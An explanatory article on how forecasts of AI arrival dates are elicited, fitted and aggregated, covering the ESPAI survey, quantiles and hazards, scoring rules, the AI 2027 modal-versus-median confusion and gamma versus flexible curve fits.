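# How forecasts of AI arrival dates are elicited, combined and reported

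## From a belief about the future to a published date

Forecasts of AI arrival dates are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work that people now do. Nobody can measure the date in advance, so researchers ask scientists who publish on AI, practised forecasters and sometimes the general public. Each person gives a few numbers. An analyst combines the numbers from hundreds or thousands of people into one curve, and most readers see only a single year taken from it.

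In September 2026 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the results of a survey it carried out in December 2024. As the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported, the researchers taken together gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist by 2042, a date that has moved earlier with every round of the survey since 2016.

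The 50% is a degree of belief. Based on the combined answers, such machines are about as likely as not to arrive by 2042, and the other 50% covers later arrival or no arrival at all. The figure does not mean that they are predicted for 2042 itself, or that half of the researchers expect them by then. To understand such a figure, it helps to start with one person's belief, before anyone has summarised it.

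### One belief, drawn as a curve

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster has 100 counters, each worth one percentage point of belief, and a row of boxes marked with years. She thinks about some milestone in AI and spreads the counters over the boxes according to how likely she finds each period. The last box in the row is for "never". The piles of counters are her probability distribution over arrival years, and they might look like this:

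| Period | Counters | Running total at the end of the period | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 20 | 30% | 22% |
| 2041–2050 | 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 2051–2060 | 15 | 65% | 30% |
| 2061–2070 | 10 | 75% | 29% |
| 2071–2080 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| After 2080 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Never | 20 | – | – |

The cumulative curve is a running total that gives, for each year, the probability that AI has reached the milestone by then. If T is the unknown arrival year, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It can rise or stay flat but cannot fall, because if AI has reached the milestone by 2040, it has also reached it by 2050.

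To find a quantile, one reads the same curve in the other direction, starting with a probability p and finding the first year at which F(t) reaches p. Her 10% quantile is 2030, and her 50% quantile, or median, is 2050. The median divides her belief in half, with half before it and half after. This doesn't mean she expects the milestone in 2050 in particular. If she spreads her counters evenly within each decade, 2050 holds two of the hundred, the same number as 2031 or 2044.

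The last column gives the hazard, which is the chance that the milestone arrives in a period given that it has not arrived before it. Between the end of year s and the end of year t, the hazard is (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)). The 2030s and the 2040s have 20 counters each, but 90 counters remain at the start of the 2030s and only 70 at the start of the 2040s, so the hazard rises from 20/90, or 22%, to 20/70, or 29%. If 2040 ends without the milestone and she has learned nothing else, she should then give a 29% chance to its arrival in the coming decade.

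Her curve stops rising at 80%. The remaining 20 points are her probability that the milestone never arrives. She therefore has no 90% quantile, because there is no year by which she is 90% confident it will have arrived. She also has no finite average arrival year, because a fifth of her belief has no year to put into the average. Her probability of "never" grows as years pass without the milestone. If it has not arrived by the end of 2070, 25 counters remain, 20 of them in the last box, so her probability of "never" has risen from 20% to 80% even though she has not changed how she originally placed the counters.

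### Two milestones with similar definitions

All of this assumes that she knows which milestone she is forecasting. The 2042 date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which includes two milestones that concern AI doing everything people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives both definitions in full.

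High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without human help, at a higher quality and a lower cost than human workers. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself (the survey's example is serving on a jury). Respondents are to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a job can be fully automatable while people still hold it everywhere. Only the HLMI definition assumes that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

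The two milestones sound close to equivalent, though respondents have consistently placed FAOL decades later.

The abbreviation HLMI is also used outside ESPAI with a different meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording that comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That standard is much lower than ESPAI's, which requires machines to beat workers on both quality and cost at every task. Here HLMI always has the ESPAI meaning.

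### Four steps and the people who take them

A belief like the one in the table becomes a headline like "50% by 2042" in four steps. Someone words a question, respondents report a few points of their belief, analysts draw a curve through each respondent's points, and then they combine the curves into one.

The survey designer defines the milestone, words the rest of the question and decides whom to ask. For the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers take one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say in how many years they think the probability of the milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In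 the fixed-years format, they say how likely the milestone is within each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last horizon is 40 years, which Grace and colleagues explain as a slip in an earlier survey that they kept for consistency. The survey randomly assigns half of the respondents to each format, and they keep that format throughout. Before the survey goes out, the designers test the questions on people who think aloud while answering, as Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

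The respondent takes over at the second step. The forecaster with the counters holds a belief with entries in eight places, but she has only three boxes to fill in. Suppose her counters are spread evenly within each decade. Under fixed probabilities, she would answer 4 years for 10% and 24 years for 50%, counting from the end of 2026, and "never" for 90%. Under fixed years, she would answer 22% within 10 years, 42% within 20 and 71% within 40. Five of these six answers are reported points, meaning pairs of a year and a probability, and all five lie on the same curve. The sixth, "never", has no year and shows only that her curve stays below 90%. Only the first format has her name a year for 50%. In the second, someone else has to estimate her median from her answers. Portfolio describes the 2024 respondents as estimating the year in which the probability reaches 50%, which fits the fixed-probabilities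 half of the earlier rounds but simplifies what the other half did.

Most respondents see only a random selection of a survey's questions, so fewer people contribute to a given date than take the survey. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,714 supplied the HLMI forecasts and 774 the FAOL forecasts.

Respondents take no part in the two remaining steps. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, points out that respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to those numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), he describes both steps as requiring the analyst's judgement.

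The third step turns each respondent's three points into a full curve. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues first discarded answers in which the probabilities fell as the years increased, since a cumulative curve cannot fall, and entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. (In 2022 they had entered it as the longest time that any other respondent gave.) They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma distribution is a standard family of smooth curves for quantities that cannot be negative, such as waiting times, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent was not asked about. An analyst who wants one result from both question formats needs curves like these, because one format produces three years at stated probabilities and the other produces three probabilities at stated horizons,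 which cannot be averaged together directly.

In the fourth step, the analyst combines the fitted curves by averaging either probabilities or years. Probability averaging takes the mean of people's probabilities for each year. If one person gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and another gives it 90%, the mean for that year is 70%. Grace and colleagues used this method to make the combined curves for 2022 and 2023. Year averaging takes the mean of the years in which people reach each probability. If the first person reaches 50% in 2050 and the second in 2036, the mean year is 2043. With either method, the analyst can use the median across people instead of the mean, which is called median pooling.

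The combined result is also a cumulative curve, and the published date is its 50% quantile. "50% by 2042" is therefore a point on that curve, and no respondent need have given that year or that probability. Because answers count from the day of the survey, the date stands for an interval of about 18 years from December 2024. Readers first saw it some 21 months later. The last two steps may differ in some details between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, because Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his new code, which lets users choose the type of curve and the combining rule, for future rounds.

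At AI Impacts, largely the same people design the questions and analyze the answers. The two roles are still worth distinguishing, because objections to a question's wording and to an averaging rule require different fixes, and neither is an objection to the respondents' beliefs.

### Who runs the surveys and platforms

Four bodies supply most of the figures that recur in discussions of AI arrival dates, and they divide the steps differently.

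AI Impacts ran ESPAI, the survey already described, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting researchers who publish at top AI venues. Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in the AI Impacts account of the survey's methods that the questions have stayed almost identical, with small updates and additions, while the pool of invited authors grew from two venues to six in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report, describes a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the general public. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, reports that the panel also includes experienced forecasters, and that the institute asks for measurable predictions and later scores their accuracy. ESPAI, by contrast, is a single questionnaire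 that AI Impacts sends out again for each round.

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where anyone with an account can enter a forecast and revise it until the question closes. For a question about a date, such as its long-running one on the first general AI system, the forecaster shapes a whole distribution on the screen. The forecaster therefore does most of the third step, within the shapes the site allows. The site then combines the individual distributions into a community forecast that changes as people update.

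The AI Futures Project is a small research organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members publish forecasts under their own names, based on a quantitative model of AI progress and their own judgement, and revise them as evidence comes in. Each forecast is one person's distribution, so there may be no fourth step.

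## What a few reported points fix about one person's belief

A second forecaster gives rounder answers than the one with the counters. She thinks an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. If she means these numbers exactly, quite a lot about her belief follows from them by arithmetic alone. But they don't determine everything about it, including some of the facts that readers tend to care about most.

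### The band around three points

Between year 5 and year 20, her cumulative curve must rise from 10% to 50%. It could rise all the way just after year 5 and then stay flat, or stay flat until just before year 20 and then rise. Because the curve cannot fall, every other possible curve lies between these two. The same reasoning applies before year 5 and after year 20, so every curve through her three points lies within a band with staircase-shaped edges. The second column of the table gives this band, and the other columns give what the points fix in each period.

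| Period | Curve lies between | Probability of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival in the period if nothing has come before it | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 0% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Years 6–20 | 10% and 50% | 40% | 44% | 3.9% |
| Years 21–50 | 50% and 90% | 40% | 80% | 5.4% |
| After year 50 | 90% and 100% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 100% | not fixed |

Her answers amount to placing 10 of 100 counters on the first five years, 40 on the next fifteen, 40 on the thirty after that, and 10 on later dates and "never" combined. Anything an analyst can work out from those four numbers holds for every curve in the band. For example, if the milestone has not arrived by the end of year 20, the chance that it arrives by the end of year 50 is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

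The last column needs more care because the periods have different lengths. Dividing 80% by thirty years would give 2.7% a year, which is too low because fewer counters remain each year. The average hazard between years s and t is ln((1 − F(s)) / (1 − F(t))) / (t − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. For years 20 to 50 this is ln(0.5/0.1)/30, or about 5.4% a year. This rate works like continuously compounded interest, so the matching chance within a single year is slightly lower, at 5.2%. Her average hazard therefore rises from one period to the next, whatever the shape of her curve between the reported points. With a constant hazard and the same median, she would have reached 10% after about 3 years instead of 5, and 90% after about 66 years instead of 50.

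For dates she did not mention, her answers fix only a range of probabilities. Her probability of arrival by year 10 is somewhere from 10% to 50%. If year 10 passes without the milestone, her probability that it comes by year 20 could be anything from 0% to 44%. The range can be even wider for a period that contains one of her reported points. Her probability of arrival between year 10 and year 30 could be anything from 0% to 80%.

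### The mean, the peak and the tail

The smallest mean arrival time that fits her answers comes from placing every counter at the early edge of its period. Ten counters go to year 0, forty to year 5, forty to year 20 and ten to year 50, and the mean is 0 + 2 + 8 + 5 = 15 years. Her answers set no upper limit on the mean, because the last period has no late edge. If arrival by year 100 were certain, the largest possible mean would be 0.5 + 8 + 20 + 10 = 38.5 years. Moving that deadline back by a year raises the largest possible mean by a tenth of a year, so certainty of arrival by year 1,000 would allow a mean of 128.5 years. As with the first forecaster, if she places any counter on "never", her mean is not finite.

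The variance, the usual measure of spread, has no upper limit for the same reason, but it does have a lower one. Even the most tightly bunched belief that fits her answers has a standard deviation of about 10.4 years.

The reported points barely constrain her most likely year. Years 6 to 20 share 40 counters, an average of 2.7 each, so the fullest year on her row of boxes holds at least 2.7 counters and could hold as many as 40. The most likely year could also fall outside those fifteen years. If she has spread her other counters evenly within their periods, it could be year 3, with all ten of her early counters on it, or instead year 80, with all of her last ten.

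Assuming that her belief has a single peak, rising steadily before it and falling steadily after it, narrows the possibilities a little. If the peak comes after year 20, every year from then until the peak must hold at least 2.7 counters, and the 40 available counters run out after fifteen such years. A similar argument limits how early the peak can come, but it can still fall anywhere from year 2 to year 35.

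She may give "never" any probability from zero to 10%. Two people with identical answers can be at opposite ends of that range: one may be sure that the milestone will come by year 60, while the other thinks that it will never come unless it comes by year 50. Only a question about a date after year 50, or about "never" itself, could distinguish them.

### People who report less

Many public forecasts consist of a single year. Someone who gives only a median of 20 years has fixed one point of the curve, so the staircase has just two wide steps. Others give only one probability for one date, such as a 10% chance within 5 years. The table compares both with the forecaster who gave three points.

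| | Three points | Median of 20 years only | 10% within 5 years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 10 | 10% to 50% | 0% to 50% | 10% to 100% |
| Probability by year 50 | 90% | 50% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
| Median | 20 years | 20 years | later than year 5, or none |
| Mean | at least 15 years | at least 10 years | at least 4.5 years |
| Mean if arrival by year 100 were certain | 15 to 38.5 years | 10 to 60 years | 4.5 to 90.5 years |

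Someone who reports only a median may be nearly certain of the date or have hardly any idea. For example, two people could both report a median of 20 years. One could believe that the milestone will come within a few months of year 20. The other could put half of her belief on next year, a small amount on year 20 and the rest on "never", so that the total passes one half only at year 20.

A single probability for a single date shows little more than which side of that date the median is on. It also gives an average hazard up to the date, here 2.1% a year, but the forecaster has not assumed that this rate continues in later years. An analyst has to add assumptions of this kind to draw any one curve through the band, and fitting a curve is one way to do so.

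### Testing a point prediction against bounds

Economists have used the same sort of bounds to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US growth and inflation. Respondents give a single number for each quantity and also divide 100% probability among ranges of possible values, which gives a histogram of their belief.

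An analyst who wants a mean or a median from such a histogram could fit a curve to it. The bounds approach instead calculates the limits between which each must lie, without assuming anything about the shape of the person's belief within each range. Suppose an economist gives 20% to inflation between 0 and 1%, 50% to inflation between 1 and 2%, and 30% to inflation between 2 and 3%. Her median must lie between 1 and 2%. Her mean would be 1.1% if all the probability in each range sat at the lower edge, and 2.1% if it all sat at the upper edge, so it must lie between those values. If she also gives 0.8% as her point prediction, it is neither her mean nor her median.

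Engelberg and colleagues found that most point predictions were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable picture of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. An inflation prediction of 0.8% from the economist above would fit that pattern.

Forecasters asked for a "best prediction" are not told what "best" means. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) starts from a passage in which Engelberg and colleagues observe that some respondents may give a mean, others a median or a mode, and others some other quantile if they would rather err on one side than the other. The choice hardly matters when a belief is symmetric and single-peaked, since the mean, median and mode coincide. Beliefs about AI arrival dates are rarely symmetric, because the date cannot be earlier than today but has no upper limit.

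When an AI researcher answers "2035" to the question of when human-level AI will come, that year may be their median estimate, the year they think most likely, or something else. It may also be earlier or later than the probability distribution they would report suggests. Economists' point forecasts tend to lean toward good news, but the direction can't be inferred from that bias here, because some people see early arrival as good news and others as a catastrophe. AI Impacts' expert survey avoids the ambiguity because it either gives respondents a probability and asks for the date, or gives them a date and asks for the probability.

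### Which summaries a scoring rule can elicit honestly

A scoring rule is a formula, set in advance, that gives a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. Under a good rule, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. Gneiting, following Osband and the 2008 paper *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, calls a summary of a belief "elicitable" if some scoring rule makes its true value the only report with the lowest expected penalty.

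The median is elicitable, and a fine of one dollar for each year of error is enough to elicit it. Suppose the forecaster considers moving her answer one year later. The move costs her a dollar if the milestone comes before her answer and saves her a dollar if it comes after. She gains on average as long as "after" is more likely, so she should stop at year 20, where the two are equally likely, whatever the rest of her curve looks like.

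Other quantiles need unequal fines. To elicit her 90% quantile, the organiser charges 10 cents for each year by which her answer is too late and 90 cents for each year by which it is too early. She then moves her answer later until arrival before it is nine times as likely as arrival after it, which happens at year 50. If she thinks the milestone might never come, her expected fine is infinite when errors are measured in years. Gneiting's general result lets the organiser replace years with any scale that keeps rising, and a scale that levels off keeps the expected fine finite. On the scale t/(t + 20), for example, year 20 counts as 0.5, year 180 as 0.9, and "never" can count as 1.

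A scoring rule can also give a forecaster a reason to report her true probability. If she states a probability q that the milestone will arrive by year 10, the organiser records 1 if it has arrived by then and 0 if it has not. Her penalty is the square of the difference between that number and q. If she believes the probability is 50%, her expected penalty is 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.26 for reporting 40% or 60%.

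The same squared penalty, applied to years, elicits the mean of anyone whose mean is finite.

The penalty used to score forecasts should match the summary that forecasters are asked to give. Gneiting simulated three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always gives the true mean, while the "pessimist" gives 0.05 every time. Under squared error, the statistician has the lower average penalty, 5.07 against 7.61. But under absolute error the pessimist does slightly better, 0.96 against 0.97, because that penalty rewards medians and the median price was less than half the mean. An organiser who asked for mean arrival times for AI and then scored them by absolute error could likewise rank a worse forecaster above a better one.

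Some summaries have no scoring rule that fits them. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) explains a test that goes back to Osband. If two beliefs agree on an elicitable summary, every mixture of the two must agree on it as well. The variance fails this test. A person certain of year 5 and a person certain of year 45 both have a variance of zero, but a person who gives each of those years a 50% chance has a variance of 400. An organiser can still calculate the variance by eliciting the mean arrival time and the mean of the squared arrival time.

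The mode passes this test but still can't be elicited, at least in continuous time. It can be elicited for whole calendar years by offering a prize for naming exactly the right year, since the best answer is then the year with the most counters. But the answer depends on the width of the boxes that time is divided into. In the belief where all ten early counters sit in year 3 and the others are spread evenly within their periods, the most likely year is year 3, with 10 counters. The most likely decade is years 11 to 20, with about 27 counters, against 23 for years 1 to 10. Boxes one month wide could change the answer again.

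A belief about the arrival date can also be described without boxes, by a smooth curve called a density that shows how concentrated probability is around each moment. Gneiting showed that a prize for coming within c years of the arrival date elicits the middle of the likeliest window 2c years wide, but he left open whether any rule could elicit the curve's peak. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no rule can if the belief may have any density. His proof depends on spikes so thin that they contain the density's highest point but almost none of the probability.

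People's actual beliefs presumably don't have such spikes, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler showed that the problem remains even if every belief is continuous and has a single peak. Imagine two forecasters whose beliefs are almost flat between year 20 and year 50, with a slight rise at year 25 for the first and at year 45 for the second. A rule that elicits the peak must give 25 a lower expected penalty than 45 under the first belief, and a higher one under the second. As the rises shrink, the two beliefs approach the same flat one, under which the two reports must then have equal expected penalties. This holds for every stretch of years and every pair of peaks inside it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler deduce that the penalty cannot depend on the report at all, so it gives forecasters no incentive to report their peak.

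Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that expected scores also cannot single out genuine tail properties, such as how quickly the far tail thins out. An organiser can still elicit the probability of arrival by year 200, because that is an ordinary probability.

In AI forecasting, these results are more useful for wording questions than for paying forecasters, since a fine for a median 20 years away may take decades to collect. Gneiting advises either disclosing the scoring rule beforehand or naming an elicitable summary. Asking "In what year do you give a 50% chance of arrival?" follows this advice because it specifies the median, which "When will it happen?" does not.

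### A median between two peaks

An honestly reported median can still mislead readers. Suppose the forecaster thinks that current methods will either produce the milestone within ten years or fail, and that a replacement would need about three more decades to mature. She puts 10 counters in the first five years, 39 in the next five, one at year 20, 40 in years 41 to 50, and the last 10 on later dates and "never". Her three answers are still 5, 20 and 50 years.

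A headline reporting her median would place the milestone 20 years from now, but she sees only a 1% chance that it will arrive at any time from year 11 to year 40.

Her median is also very sensitive to small shifts in her belief. If she moves two counters from the two late years nearest the end of the row into the first decade, her median drops from year 20 to about year 10. If she instead moves two from the first decade to years 40 to 49, it jumps past year 40. Each change shifts only 2% of her belief and need not affect her 10% or 90% answers, but a reader who saw only the medians would think she had changed her mind about AI.

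Asking the same person for more points would reveal the gap. If a survey asked for her probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, the horizons that AI Impacts uses for HLMI, she would answer 49%, 50% and 50%. These answers show that she sees almost no chance of HLMI arriving between 10 and 40 years from now.

### What "2027" meant in *AI 2027*

Readers can also mistake a most likely year for a median. The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task during 2027. Because that year is in the title, readers could easily conclude that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the milestone would probably arrive by then.

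AI 2027 includes a note, added to its opening in November 2025, that its writers do not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be built. When the scenario was published, 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year", and their medians were "somewhat longer". The body of the scenario also uses the word "median". It describes the pace of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess" and treats a pace up to about five times slower or faster as plausible. This median is for how fast events move once they are under way, not for the year in which they begin.

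The year 2027 started out as Daniel Kokotajlo's median. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained at its launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland gave much the same account more than a year later in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), adding that practically everyone on the team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

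The medians were available at the time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They published their own forecasts and a combined one from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. The table shows the overall judgements from April 2025, with the ends of each 80% interval read as the 10% and 90% quantiles.

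| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2026 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| FutureSearch | 2027 | 2033 | after 2050 |

No median in the table is 2027. Lifland's 10% quantile is four years before his median, and his 90% quantile is more than twenty years after it. A distribution skewed this way usually peaks before its median, but his three numbers do not show where. They are consistent with any probability from 10% to just under 50% that a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic could name 2027 as one of the most likely years in their model-based forecasts because they had simulated whole distributions.

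This confusion affected news coverage when the authors published a new model and later dates. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed his timeline. In January 2026 Lifland responded in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent and others. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. The model's date was a third kind of figure, the output when every input takes its median value, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated arrival dates. The website also displayed the result of Lifland's inputs by default, which some articles presented as Kokotajlo's view.

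The size of the error from measuring the change from 2027 depends on the forecaster. AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Counting a bare year as its midpoint, as the post does, his median moved by about two and a half years, while a comparison that starts from 2027 gives about three and a half. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to January 2035, which is about three and a half years, but starting from 2027 gives seven and a half. The newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later than before. Lifland concedes that the right comparison was hard to make, since the authors had not reported their old medians or their new modal year very prominently.

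## Drawing a full curve through three points

Lifland and Jurkovic could name a most likely year because they had simulated whole distributions. An ESPAI respondent reports only three points, so an analyst has to draw the rest of the curve.

Analysts do not always need a full curve. Adamczewski, whose reanalysis of the 2023 data was published by AI Impacts in December 2024, writes that the raw answers may be preferable for someone interested in one question in one format. Curves let an analyst fill in other years, merge the two question formats, and combine HLMI with FAOL, whose last horizons differ. They also let an analyst compare rounds. "Within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 round and by 2043 in the 2023 round, so an analyst needs curves to estimate how the fixed-years respondents' probability for 2043 changed.

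### Two adjustable numbers and three answers

The gamma distribution that ESPAI's analysts used has the cumulative curve

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The number θ stretches or compresses the time axis, and k sets the form of the curve. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with a larger k the hazard starts at zero and rises. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the squared error

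L = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability at one of her three reported points and p̂ᵢ is the fitted curve's probability at the same date.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so it can pass through two chosen points but generally not a third. Because θ only stretches the time axis, k alone determines the ratio between the times until the 10% and 50% dates. Matching those two dates fixes both k and θ, and therefore the 90% date.

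For the forecaster who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, the gamma curve through the first two points has k of about 1.5 and θ of about 17, and it reaches 90% between years 52 and 53. That is close to her third answer, so a gamma curve fits her answers well. If she had said 150 years for 90%, no gamma curve could have passed through all three points. Adamczewski's tables of raw responses show that her three answers were also the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI in 2023.

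### Fits that miss the outer points

To see how often this matters, Adamczewski ranked the gamma fits from best to worst and plotted nine from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. He noticed that the poorer curves usually passed close to two points and missed the third badly, rather than missing all three by a little. In the worst cases, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point.

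One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it just over 99.98%. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but the odds differ 777-fold, from 9 to 1 for the respondent to about 7,000 to 1 for the curve. In another case, around the 84th percentile of the ranking, the odds at the 10% point were wrong by a factor of 13.

Adamczewski blames the squared error. Because a fitted probability must lie between 0% and 100%, a curve that is too high at a 90% answer or too low at a 10% answer adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the total. Missing the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. When a respondent's answers do not suit a gamma curve, the smallest total therefore often comes from matching two points exactly and missing an outer one.

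His proposed replacement is the log loss,

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)],

which has no such ceiling. As the fitted probability approaches 100% at a point where the respondent said 90%, the second term grows without limit. Suppose one curve gives 80% at that point and another gives the 99.98% in Adamczewski's example. Their squared errors are almost equal. Under log loss, the second curve's penalty, measured from that of a perfect fit, is about 15 times the first's.

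Adamczewski found that log loss removed the extreme errors. He estimated informally that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, though most of its fits were close to those from log loss. But log loss does not make a gamma curve any more flexible. Consider a respondent who answers 10, 20 and 150 years:

| | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 150 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
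| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 20 years |
| Gamma fitted by squared error | 10% | 50% | almost 100% | 20 years |
| Gamma fitted by log loss | 21% | 35% | 92% | 35 years |

His answers don't fit a gamma distribution. The squared-error curve is above 99% by year 60, which understates his doubts about the long run. The log-loss curve reflects those doubts but moves his median back 15 years, even though he stated it outright. Most people know the survey by its 50% date, so it is hard to call the log-loss curve an improvement.

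### Curves that pass through every point

An alternative is to stop using a gamma distribution. Adamczewski argues that a fitted curve should at least pass through the points the respondent gave, unless the analyst has a good theoretical reason to override them. For example, believing that a quantity is the sum of many small independent contributions is a reason to impose a normal distribution. He knows of no comparable reason to use a gamma here and found no justification for it in earlier analyses. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues describe the gamma curve as a way to approximate a respondent's distribution.

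Adding a third adjustable number may not be enough. The generalised gamma distribution has three, but after extensive trials Adamczewski concluded, without a proof, that it cannot match every set of three points. He instead used "flexible distributions", smooth curves that he built by interpolation, which fills in values between known points. They match any number of points exactly, and an analyst can give them an earliest date, a latest date or both. The fitted curves are public, so other researchers can check them, but the full method for producing them is proprietary to MakeDistribution, a tool he developed.

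A looser fit has some justification. ESPAI respondents gave round numbers in a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, by Grace and colleagues' estimate, and someone who typed "50 years" might as easily have typed 45 or 60. Fitting a curve exactly through such answers implies more precision than they have. This would be a better defence of the gamma if its errors were small and spread over all three points, but in the poor fits that Adamczewski found, the curve passes exactly through two rough answers and misses the third.

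### Why the combined curve barely moves

Although some of these fits are poor, better ones hardly changed the survey's results. The combined curve stayed almost the same when Adamczewski replaced squared error with log loss, and changed barely more when he replaced the gamma with his flexible distributions. Using a Weibull distribution, another standard family for waiting times, or the generalised gamma also made little difference under either loss.

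He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable. He adds that he does not fully understand it, since the errors at several of the reported points tended to be in one direction.

Part of the answer is probably that the combined curve is an average of probabilities. A 777-fold error in one person's odds can be an error of 10 percentage points in their probability. If 15% of respondents had 10-point errors in the same direction at the same date, the average would move by 1.5 points. In practice, the errors fall at different dates and in both directions.

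A shift of 1.5 percentage points changes the forecast date little where the combined curve is steep. With the original method, Adamczewski's curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. It climbs about two points a year, so a 1.5-point shift moves the date by less than a year. Steepness can't be the whole explanation, because errors between the reported points can be larger. By year 60, the squared-error curve for the respondent in the table above is over 99%, while his answers allow any probability from 50% to 90%.

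Other processing details can matter as much. Grace and colleagues note in the preprint that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. The 2016 survey's date was 2061, so those changes cut the apparent shift between the two surveys from two years to one.

### Where the choice still matters

Further along a curve, the same 1.5-point shift can move a date by decades. With the original method, the combined FAOL curve in Adamczewski's reanalysis reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. It rises 30 points in 733 years, an average of one point every 24 years, so a 1.5-point shift there would move the date by about 37 years. The 2843 date is also far beyond the range of the fixed-years questions.

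How much a family of curves adds is easiest to see when two answers are fixed and the rest is left open. Suppose a forecaster says only that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. A Weibull curve, a gamma curve and a lognormal curve (one in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution) can each pass exactly through both points:

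| | Weibull | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 50 | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| Probability by year 100 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Mean arrival time | 24 years | 25 years | 36 years |
| Hazard per year at year 50 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Hazard per year at year 100 | 8.4% | 5.5% | 1.8% |

The Weibull formula is F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k), and fitting it to the two points gives k ≈ 1.36 and λ ≈ 26 years. For the lognormal, the median of 20 years sets the centre, and the 10% point gives a standard deviation of about 1.08 on the logarithmic scale.

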